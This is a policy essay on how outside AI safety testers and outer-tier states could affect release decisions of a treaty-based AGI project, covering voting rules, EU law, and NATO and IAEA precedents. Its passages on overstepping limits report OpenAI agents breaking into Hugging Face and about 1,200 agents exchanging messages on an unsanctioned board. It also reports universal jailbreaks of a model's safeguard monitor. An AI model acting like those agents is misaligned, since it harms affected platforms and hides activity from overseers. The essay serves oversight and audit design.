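Outside testers have often persuaded AI companies to fix a particular fault, but rarely to postpone a release. The clearest postponement of 2026 came at the request of the US government, which could have insisted. A joint project would have a similar bias under the voting rules in the Forethought draft. A finding could stop a release if it convinced the US government or enough of the other founding members, but outer-tier states could not stop a release by themselves.

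### Where a finding can get stuck

Suppose an outer-tier scientist discovers that a new model will help a user design a pathogen. This finding can affect the release decision only if the scientist has permission to report it and the report arrives before the project decides. Someone in the project must also have a duty to answer the report, and someone with a vote or other power must act on it. Company testing has had problems at each of these stages.

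Secrecy rules can limit what outside evaluators report. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. When METR (2025) reviewed the safety tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish, OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between a draft paper and the final version. The removal request didn't change METR's conclusions, but the reference concerned OpenAI's response to one of METR's most urgent recommendations. A government scientist under a similar contract could not freely brief a parliament or the other states that would have to vote.

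Late access is harder to fix. The American executive order of June 2026 provides for companies to give the government up to 30 days with a model before wider release, according to Fortune (2026). Thirty calendar days is about 21 working days, so an evaluation that takes 20 working days would leave about one day to read the report and act on it. Access may also not come at all. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Britain's early testing was under threat.

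A developer can still leave a finding unanswered when it arrives on time. The best record of a developer's reply comes from METR's review of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it in biology and hacking, and METR checked the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others, while METR's own table lists eight as adopted.

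Some of the changes improved the evidence. OpenAI corrected a biology test that had overstated models' performance and reran it on all the models. It also added training data that resembled the test more closely. METR counted five of its six most urgent recommendations as implemented.

The sixth was a request for clear criteria for "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. METR could therefore improve the measurement without learning what result would have changed the decision.

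OpenAI had also agreed to consider only recommendations that concerned the tests themselves and that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. An earlier version of its guidelines had invited suggestions about safeguards too. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights, the only irreversible step. A duty to reply does little for an outer-tier state if the project decides which questions it has to answer.

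Findings also need to go to someone who has nothing to lose by taking them seriously. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a risk-monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, that would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each development checkpoint. The project would also plan in advance what to do if it discovered an unacceptable risk. The paper describes internal arrangements, but outside scientists could send their results to the same team.

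### What testing did to GPT-5.6

Two governments examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in the summer of 2026, but only one could hold back its release. This allows an unusually direct comparison.

The American government first intervened because it was worried about what the model could do. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. An unnamed source said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be certain of the safeguards.

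The limited launch that followed on 26 June covered around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI called its participation voluntary but opposed making such a process the long-term default. The White House cleared a wider launch after technical tests and talks with the company's executives, as Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. The general release followed on 9 July, so the restriction lasted about two weeks.

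Britain's AISI tested the model's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI could read the reasoning of the monitor that screens conversations, the exact wording of its policies and its live verdicts. In every round, often within hours, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks, meaning prompts that defeat the safeguards across many requests. The jailbreaks did not seem to make the model less capable.

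OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks that AISI reported and worked to block them. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, but OpenAI still released the model.

The American request delayed the release even though, as far as the public record shows, it rested on a general concern about capability, while AISI's demonstrations of failures led to no delay. The obvious explanation is a difference in power, but it may also have mattered that AISI is not known to have asked for a delay and that OpenAI had a case for going ahead. OpenAI argued that the model was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks, so wide access would help defenders, and that an attacker who got past one safeguard would still face others.

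A careful decision-maker could accept AISI's findings and still approve the release. The difficulty for an outer-tier state is that OpenAI alone weighed those findings against the benefits of launching. AISI had much deeper access to the safeguards than most testers get, which led to better repairs but gave it no say in whether to launch.

Outsiders also need to check repairs, because a developer can sincerely announce that it has fixed a fault when nobody outside knows whether the fix works. After AISI broke the safeguards on the previous model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated them several times. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI could not verify how well the final safeguards held up because the version OpenAI deployed had a configuration problem.

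### Who could stop a release under the Forethought draft

Under Forethought's draft, deploying a model is a major decision that needs two-thirds of the votes. Votes are allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founding members would together hold 15%, and countries in good standing would share 10%. Non-founding members could buy the remaining 23%. The main text also requires two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine) to agree, but the treaty text in the appendix omits this condition.

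This first version of the calculation assumes that states with votes hold all the equity outside the founding group, that the eight smaller founders hold 1.875% each, and that an abstention counts as a vote against. It also assumes that companies have bought no equity, because they would have no votes under the draft.

If the founders voted together, they would then have 67%, just over the 66.67% needed to pass a major decision. The holders of the remaining 33% would be a third of a percentage point short of the share needed to block one.

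| Founders voting against a release | Votes of the other founders | Extra votes needed from outside the founding group | Do six of the nine founders agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | None | Yes |
| One | 65.1% | 1.5 points | Yes |
| Two | 63.3% | 3.4 points | Yes |
| Three | 61.4% | 5.3 points | Yes |
| Four | 59.5% | 7.2 points | No |
| All eight except the United States | 52.0% | 14.7 points | No |

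If one founder opposes the release, outside votes matter only slightly, because the release's supporters would have to win over less than a twentieth of them. Even that depends on the dissenter having a large enough share of the vote. If New Zealand were the dissenter and held less than a third of a percentage point, the other founders could approve the release without it.

Most outer-tier states would have very few votes to bargain with. Half of the reserved 10% of equity would go to countries in equal amounts and half according to population. If every country outside the founding group were in good standing, India would receive about 1% of the project, Brazil 0.17% and Kenya 0.07%. The draft also leaves unclear whether the reserved equity carries votes.

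The condition in the main text offers a better route because it would let any four founders block a release, however few shares they held. Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands would be enough, and all four signed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing before release. An outer-tier institute with an alarming result should take it to those four governments before seeking votes elsewhere.

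#### What happens when companies buy equity

The draft does not specify whether company-held equity still counts towards the total used to calculate a two-thirds majority. If it does not, every share a company buys increases the founders' share of the vote. Once companies owned a little over 2.3% of the project, the founders could reach two-thirds of the remaining votes without one of their members. If companies owned 22%, the United States alone would have two-thirds, although the main text would still require five other founders to agree.

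If company equity does count towards the total, it has the same effect as a permanent vote against. Suppose companies bought the whole 23% and the reserved 10% also carried no votes. Approving a release would then take almost all of the founders' 67%, so any of the eight smaller founders could veto it. Negotiators could easily overlook the clause on counting company equity, but it would determine whether Washington could approve a release alone or the smallest founder could block one.

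#### When and how the question is put

A finding is much more useful before a release than after it. Opponents can block a release with a little over a third of the votes, but once the model is released, they would have to win a vote to withdraw it. The draft does not list withdrawal as a major decision, so a simple majority might be enough, but the United States holds 52% of the votes and could defeat the proposal. If withdrawal were treated as a major decision, it would be even harder to pass.

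The two-thirds rule would not apply to some other important choices. The draft's list of major decisions does not include starting a training run or admitting outside testers, so the United States could decide both alone. The list does include "when to deploy a model", but the draft does not specify whether this covers use inside the project. If it does not, outside findings would have no formal effect on the project's use of models to help build their successors.

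Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which the draft is based, had a rule that gave more weight to states outside the leading group. According to Forethought's history, the United States began with 60.1% of the votes but needed another 12.5 points for important decisions, so it had to win some European support. On budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them.

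Both rules require the United States to win about 31% of the votes held by others. But in the AGI draft, the other founders hold just enough votes to supply that share, so nobody else has to agree.

Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. This may mean that the United States took its partners' objections seriously, or that the partners avoided votes they expected to lose. The United States had also promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements of 1973 limited it to 40% of the votes and ended its company's management of the system. The AGI draft includes a similar promise, but the renegotiation could come as late as five years after AGI is developed. By then the project would have made the releases that outer-tier states most wanted to influence.

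### Pressure without votes

Publication is the easiest way to put pressure on the project. It can reach voters and legislators in the inner-tier states, as well as the founders whose votes matter. But it would put less pressure on a monopoly than on a company with rivals, and scientists would often have to leave out their most persuasive evidence for security reasons.

Control of **chip supplies** gives more leverage, but very few states have it. Forethought suggests that countries in the supply chain could threaten to withhold chips, or the machines that make them, to get the United States to join an international project. Most of these countries would be founding members, so the inner tier would hold most of this leverage. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is the exception.

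An embargo would also take effect slowly, since chips already installed would keep working. Under the draft, supplier countries would promise deliveries as part of the bargain, so they could not lawfully withhold chips later over a safety finding unless the treaty they signed allowed it.

States could threaten to withdraw money or people. The project would sell the 23% of equity in stages to pay for successive training runs. If a run cost $1 trillion and investors paid in proportion to their equity, that share would raise about $230 billion. If a group of states refused to buy the next stage after the project left a finding unanswered, the next run would be hard to fund unless companies bought the equity instead. Forethought also mentions that governments could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, though many of the best researchers might then emigrate.

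Leaving the arrangement is a weaker threat than it looks. European governments considered building a rival to Intelsat but dropped the idea because they lacked the technology. If an outer-tier state left the AGI treaty, the founders could revoke its good standing without any outside votes, and it would then lose all AI-related trade with members.

### The power of a large market

A government can also make access to its market depend on safety, whether or not it has a vote in the project. The European Union has gone furthest in doing this. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the company's documents are not enough. An independent scientific panel can prompt an investigation by issuing an alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an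 API or other technical means, including source code.

These powers tie findings to decisions more firmly than any voluntary arrangement does. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request safeguards. The Commission can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation.

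The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the law. Signatories commit to deciding in advance how much systemic risk they would accept, and to going ahead only if a model stays within that limit. They also agree, with some exceptions, to bring in independent evaluators. But the company sets the limit and is the first to judge whether a model stays within it, and the Commission can intervene only later.

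The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues link the three standards it mentions, from best practice to more innovative methods, to their own three access levels. They suggest the deepest level might suit cases where the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation. An outer-tier state could make the same argument in treaty talks, because a test that can delay a release ought to be more reliable than one that only informs the public.

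European law might not apply to a joint project. The Act's definition of a provider includes public bodies, but a treaty might give the project legal immunity, as treaties commonly do for international organisations. The Act also exempts models used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it mainly concerns models on the European market. It probably wouldn't cover a model that the project used only for its own research in the United States. EU law would bind Germany and the Netherlands while they helped direct the project, and the other founders might press them to agree to an exemption.

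Few other states could imitate the EU, because a project might redesign a release to keep 450 million fairly rich customers but would probably just leave a small market. Even Britain still relies on voluntary testing. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Such a law would have to specify whether a test covers only the model or also the tools, logins and network access that turn it into an agent, according to the same article.

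### Consultation in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group

In the mid-1960s, NATO faced a similar question about states that would live with a dangerous technology but not control it. West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons, yet NATO's plans involved using American ones there. The United States had discussed a jointly owned nuclear fleet with its allies, but eventually offered them a committee instead, the Nuclear Planning Group, which NATO set up in December 1966.

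NATO's Nuclear Planning Group brings together the defence ministers of every member except France, including those with no nuclear weapons on their soil. They discuss the safety and security of the weapons, where to station them and when the alliance might use them. The United States keeps custody of its bombs in Europe, and only the American president can release them. NATO says that a nuclear mission by the alliance also needs the group's explicit political approval. But the United States could still act outside NATO, and in its 1962 guidelines the alliance promised consultation only if time and circumstances allowed.

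The allies had more influence over general rules than they could have had over a particular launch. British and German ministers drafted much of the group's first guidelines on using tactical nuclear weapons, which NATO adopted in 1969. States without nuclear weapons thus helped write the policy an American president would have during a crisis, though the president could depart from it.

Outer-tier states could aim for similar influence. Under the Forethought draft, AI development would follow a responsible scaling policy, which sets the safeguards a project needs at each level of capability. Adopting the policy would take two-thirds of the votes. A consultative group could help write it and choose which test results would require a pause. This might do more good than commenting on each release after the project has spent the money and announced the date.

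Consultation should be easier over AI than over nuclear weapons, because a president might have only minutes to decide on a launch, while a project plans a release for weeks. The project could therefore seldom claim that it had no time to consult. But the outer-tier states would have less leverage than several NATO allies had. Those allies provided bases and the aircraft that would carry American bombs, so Washington needed their cooperation to carry out its plans. An AGI project would not need the cooperation of Kenya or Brazil to release a model.

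The group also had to trust what Washington told it about American weapons. Allied ministers could debate policy without inspecting a warhead, but outer-tier ministers would need their own scientists' results, because the project itself might not know whether its model was safe.

### Terms that would connect access to decisions

For outside findings to affect the project's decisions, the treaty would need at least four terms: guaranteed notice, a right to publish, a duty to reply and a trigger for delay. Each would address an obstacle that outside testers have already met, but nobody has tried a delay controlled by foreign scientists.

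The project should guarantee every participating state notice before releasing a model or starting to use one internally. A workable timetable would allow 20 working days for testing and five each for the report, the project's reply and the members' vote. That makes seven weeks, which is too long for internal models that the project replaces every few weeks. The project could allow a shorter test for minor updates and keep the full period for large gains in capability. Giving a model new tools or permissions should count as changing it.

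Scientists should have the right to send their full report to all member governments on the day they finish it, and to publish their conclusions on a fixed date whether or not the project has replied. The project could propose redactions to protect secrets or prevent misuse, but an independent panel would decide on them. The scientists should be free to disclose whether a redaction affected their conclusions, as METR was at Anthropic.

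OpenAI accepted a similar condition for METR's investigation of its agents. After the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their account, reposted by beSpacific as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), begins with a public statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it.

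The project should have to answer each finding in writing, saying what it changed and why it rejected anything. The testers should choose the questions, including whether the project should release the model at all, and should get to test the final version, to avoid a repeat of the uncertainty over GPT-5.5. The voting members would receive the finding with the reply, so that they heard both sides.

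A treaty would let outsiders trigger a delay if results met conditions that the parties had agreed in advance. Developers already set such triggers for themselves. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation, run by OpenAI itself, that a model has to go through before internal use.

The number of institutes that must agree before a release is delayed strongly affects how often safe models are held back and how often real flaws are missed. Suppose 20 institutes test each model independently, and each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If any one of them could delay a release, about 64% of safe models would be delayed. If three had to agree, the figure would fall to about 8%. But requiring three would also let more real flaws through. If each institute had a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, the release would be delayed in about 32% of cases,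 compared with 88% if one institute were enough.

Reproducing the finding would be a better safeguard than counting institutes. Any state could delay a release by five working days while a second team tried to reproduce its finding. A jailbreak or a dangerous ability is usually quick to confirm once someone knows where to look. If the second team succeeded, the delay would continue until the project had fixed the problem and the testers had checked the fix. If it failed, the release would go ahead. A state that raised several alarms nobody could reproduce would lose the right to trigger delays for a year. The procedure would work poorly for suspicions of a hidden objective, because a second team might not be able to confirm them even if they were true.

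The members would still need a way to override a delay, since a confirmed fault might be minor or the release might be urgent. If two-thirds of all votes were enough, the founders could override every delay by voting together. The treaty could borrow from Intelsat and also require a third of the votes held outside the founding group (11 of the 33 points). Amending this rule would have to require the same outside support. Otherwise the founders could remove it on their own, because the draft lets two-thirds of the votes amend the treaty.

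The inner-tier states would probably resist the override rule more than anything else on this list. If they refused it, outer-tier states could settle for a delay that expired after ten working days. The delay would not let them stop a release, but it would give them time to publish the finding and take it to the four founders who could stop it.

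## Could weak access be worse than none?

The inner-tier states might refuse most of those terms and offer less, such as a few weeks of API access and a seat on an advisory board. An outer-tier state could be worse off for accepting. Weak tests miss most faults, but a government that has sent its own scientists will find it easier to tell its parliament that the project is safe and to give up its right to train models.

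Whether weak access is worse than none depends mostly on what the state does after its tests find no problems. If it gives nothing up because of that result, weak tests can do it little harm. No outer-tier state exists yet, so the evidence comes from theories of auditing and participation, audits in other fields, and nuclear inspections.

### How a shallow check lends credibility

Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* is the classic account of checks that comfort people without telling them much. Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), studied how audits had spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. According to LSE's summary of the research, auditing had grown well beyond its old role as a neutral way to gather evidence. Political demands for accountability drove this growth, and Power doubted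 that audits could deliver what people expected of them. Auditors often check whether an organisation has the right procedures, which is easier than checking whether its work is good, and the organisation learns to produce the right paperwork.

Shallow checks can therefore persist even if they don't work well. Power notes in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that, according to theorists, organisations adopt practices of dubious effectiveness because these make them look legitimate. An AGI project would have this motive too. A visit by foreign scientists would be visible and fairly cheap, and the project could mention it whenever anyone asked about safety.

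*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) is about power rather than evidence. It ranks the ways authorities involve citizens on eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Arnstein calls consultation, the fourth rung, a legitimate step towards full participation, but a sham if nothing else accompanies it (passage reprinted in Connection Newspapers' *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*). On the fifth rung, placation, citizens may advise but the authorities keep "the continued right to decide". Citizens can negotiate only from the sixth rung, partnership, upwards.

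AISI's work on GPT-5.6 would sit on one of those two rungs, because OpenAI made repairs in response but decided alone whether to launch. The repairs were real, so the work was hardly a sham. Arnstein's ladder measures only influence, and a state can learn a good deal from a low rung. The ladder is more useful as a warning about advisory boards, which can appear to offer a say in decisions without giving one.

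The usual name for this problem in AI policy is audit-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes how an inadequate audit gives false assurance that a company is following laws and norms, and may excuse the harms it was supposed to reduce. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) call current approaches to AI auditing potentially "actively harmful". They argue that industry-led audits lack credibility and undermine other efforts. An outer-tier state should worry about this too, since a weak inspection scheme could use up the political will for a better one.

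Forensic science shows how audit-washing can happen without anyone breaking a rule. American crime laboratories use software to estimate how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect, and they have to test the software before using it in real cases. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared five published test reports with the standard for such tests. All five could pass as compliant, yet they fell short of the standard's goals at every stage. The standard's drafters wanted laboratories to restrict the software's use wherever it failed, but the laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no restrictions. They could do this because the standard called for them to "address" or "consider" various matters without specifying a minimum amount of testing.

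Five reports are a small sample, but the consequences can be serious. Jin and colleagues cite a federal court that treated compliance with the standard as a reason to admit the software's results as evidence. In two other cases, judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the range in which the laboratory had shown that the software worked. A report can protect people by stating its limits, but may harm them if it only declares compliance.

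Agreed access can also turn out to be of little use in practice. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) lists examples from research on social media. Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation, and in other cases companies repeatedly delayed promised data or supplied data with errors that undermined published work.

### What a passed test is worth

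The earlier calculation of what a clean result is worth assumed that a safe model always passes, but real tests can also flag safe models. Let *p* be the chance that a model is unsafe before the test, *d* the share of unsafe models that the test catches and *f* the share of safe models that it wrongly flags. The chance that a model that passes is unsafe is then *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

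The table applies this to 1,000 imaginary models, of which 100 are unsafe, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Share of unsafe models caught | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a passing model is unsafe | Chance that a flagged model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% | 64% |
| 30% | 70 | 855 | 7.6% | 40% |
| 5% | 95 | 855 | 10% | 10% |

The 80% test cuts the risk by more than three quarters, and the 30% test cuts it by less than a quarter. The 5% test is worthless because it flags safe and unsafe models at the same rate. But all three tests pass between 87% and 95% of models, so the public would hear similarly reassuring results from each.

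A weak test can leave a state worse off if it leads the state to drop its precautions. Suppose that a state without access takes precautions against every model, such as keeping it out of hospitals and the power grid, and that these prevent half the harm. The 100 unsafe models then do as much damage as 50 would with no precautions. Now suppose the state gets the test that catches 30% of unsafe models, and the project withdraws every model that fails. If the state drops its precautions for models that pass, the remaining 70 unsafe models do their full damage, which is more than before. If it keeps its precautions, the damage falls from 50 to 35.

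The calculation generously assumes that the project withdraws the models that fail. If the project released every model, and the state kept its precautions only for those that had failed, even the 80% test would leave the damage at 60. A state with no influence over releases can use the test in this example only to decide when to relax its precautions. The calculation also leaves out the drawbacks of the precautions, which may be large if they keep a safe and useful model out of hospitals. A state could reasonably accept some extra risk to avoid those drawbacks, but it would need to know roughly which row of the table applied to it.

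Auditors can catch more by using more data and computing power, as well as by getting deeper access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared automated auditors trained with different amounts of all three. Data and computing power mattered more than access for estimating whether small classifiers treated two groups differently. Access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting that a developer had reported a false answer. When the auditors tried to detect lies by four language models, most of the improvement came from seeing one hidden layer, and deeper access sometimes made them worse at recognising new kinds of lie.

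These were controlled experiments on fairly narrow tasks. They suggest that a state with limited access could sometimes compensate with more queries, but probably not when it suspects the project of deceiving it.

### Inspected sites and a secret programme

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under rules from the early 1970s, routine inspections covered only agreed "strategic points" inside the facilities Iraq had declared.

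Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, shows that on 27 November 1990, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the IAEA announced that its inspectors could account for all material under safeguards. Two weeks later, an MP asked the foreign office minister Douglas Hogg to seek a report on how reliable the inspection had been. Hogg replied, "No; we have confidence in the IAEA's safeguards inspection procedures."

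After the Gulf War, inspectors returned to Iraq with much wider powers from the UN Security Council and found an extensive weapons programme. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning et al., 2010) describes the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, where Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. Elsewhere on the site, Iraq had separated plutonium and worked on enriching uranium, partly in buildings next to the ones under inspection. It had larger plants in other parts of the country. In November 1991, Hogg told Parliament that Iraq had circumvented the safeguards (Hansard, 1991).

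The old inspections checked declared material reasonably well, and Rosenthal and colleagues credit them with deterring diversion from declared stocks. But governments treated a finding about declared material as reassurance about the whole country, and Iraq's programme went undetected for a decade. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004), written when Baute headed the IAEA's Iraq office, blames the whole international community for assuming that states would keep their promises.

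Some of the gaps have close parallels in AI. Iraq did not have to tell the agency about a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so it could legally build most of one in secret. A project that had to register models only shortly before using them could finish training an unsafe one before any outsider knew. The agency could also request special inspections of undeclared sites, but officials had come to see such requests as confrontational. Before 1993 it had carried out only one such inspection, at Romania's own request.

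Iraq's case clearly shows that weak inspections can miss what matters most, but it is weaker evidence that they are worse than none. One parliamentary answer does not show that the inspections changed British policy, and Britain was at war with Iraq about five weeks later anyway. Without inspections, Iraq might have used its declared material for weapons.

### How the nuclear rules became stronger

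The agency first made changes that needed no new treaty. In 1992 it required earlier notice of new plants, and in 1995 its governing board accepted environmental sampling, which can reveal traces of undeclared work. The board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that adopts the protocol gives inspectors access to every building on its nuclear sites, tells them much more about its nuclear industry and lets them follow up inconsistencies elsewhere. Baute argues that with these powers, inspectors would have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha.

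Adoption is voluntary and has been slow. By 30 June 2025, 144 states had protocols in force, according to the IAEA. EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, reports that Guinea and Somalia joined them in 2026.

Better detection also did not guarantee compliance. In 1992, samples from North Korea indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, although it had admitted to doing so only once. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste stores, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty.

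Supporters of limited access can cite the protocol as proof that weak rights can grow. But Rosenthal and colleagues attribute its success partly to American leadership and to Iraq's inability, after its defeat, to influence the agency. The most powerful states were mainly strengthening inspections of other countries. In an AGI project, outer-tier states would be asking the United States to accept stronger inspections of a project it led, without a case like Iraq's to support their request.

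### The case for starting small

A state would often gain nothing by refusing weak access. If Kenya turned down three weeks of API access, the project would go ahead anyway and Kenya would know less about it. Holding out for better access makes sense mainly for states whose refusal would harm the project, such as mid-sized economies that could train a model together.

Investigators can learn a great deal even from narrow access. The outside inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents limited investigators to seven agreed questions and did not let them query the main model involved, terms that Goyal and colleagues criticise. The investigators still found that roughly 700 agents had taken part directly, where earlier accounts had suggested one or two. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) adds that about 1,200 agents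 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. A state that had rejected these terms as inadequate would have missed all of these findings.

Building skill is another reason to accept weak access. The IAEA's Iraq team started with three professionals and grew to more than 20. When most of its staff left at the end of 1993, the newcomers had to relearn what the team had known. An institute that waits for full access before hiring anyone would waste much of that access learning how to use it. Scientists also need practical experience to know which further rights are worth requesting.

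Access may also make the project more careful. A manager who expects outsiders to read the test transcripts has a reason to fix problems first. Baute concedes that deterrence is hard to measure, but believes that the tough inspections of the 1990s prevented any prohibited work on a significant scale in Iraq. A modest effect could reverse the earlier result. If the prospect of testing reduced the number of unsafe models from 100 to 60, the 30% test would let 42 through. Even if the state relaxed after every pass, those models would do 42 units of damage, compared with 50 without access.

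Several weak tests can also add up to a strong one if they are truly independent, like the rival testing teams suggested earlier. A model that passes five such tests, each of which catches 30% of unsafe models, has only a 2.4% chance of being unsafe, though about 23% of safe models would fail at least one.

These arguments make a good case for accepting weak access, but not for giving up much to get it. The state can gain deterrence and skill without announcing that the project is safe or dropping its precautions. The stronger nuclear rules also came only after a secret weapons programme was discovered. They took 25 years to develop, from the model agreement of 1972 to the protocol of 1997, whereas an AGI project might make its most dangerous decisions within months.

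### Telling growth from show

The best early sign of whether access is real is whether the testers may report that they cannot reach a conclusion. If the treaty allows only "pass" or "fail", the access is probably for show. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and drew conclusions for 175. It drew none for the other 15 because their agreements used an old text that gave it too little information. For 75 states, it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For 92 others, it concluded this only about declared material, in most cases because it was still checking for anything undeclared. An AI inspectorate with API access should likewise be able to report which dangerous abilities it found and refuse to give a verdict on hidden objectives.

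Testers should also measure how many flaws they miss. An independent team could plant flaws in copies of the project's model, and the testers could publish the share they find. If they found 6 out of 20, they would be much closer to the table's 30% row than to its 80% row. Planted flaws are an imperfect guide to natural ones, but a project that refused even this exercise would be asking states to trust a test of unknown quality.

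Any plan to expand access should include dates. States could measure the expansion using the levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and give up their own options in stages as the testers reach higher levels. States could let their promise not to train expire unless the project grants fine-tuning rights within a year, which would give the project a reason to grant them. If the project promised only to "consider" deeper access later, the agreement would repeat the mistake in the forensic standard.

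How the project responds to a failure reveals more about testers' access than any promise it makes. After inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear programme, the IAEA's members reviewed the rules and gave inspectors more access. If testers miss a serious fault and the project responds by narrowing the next test, or by deciding for itself which models must be tested, their access is shrinking regardless of how the treaty describes it.

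States should also use their rights early and on routine matters. Special inspections were available for two decades before Iraq, but they were so rare that asking for one amounted to an accusation. If an outer-tier state requests an unscheduled check every few months, with no particular suspicion, it can more easily request one when it has good reason to worry.
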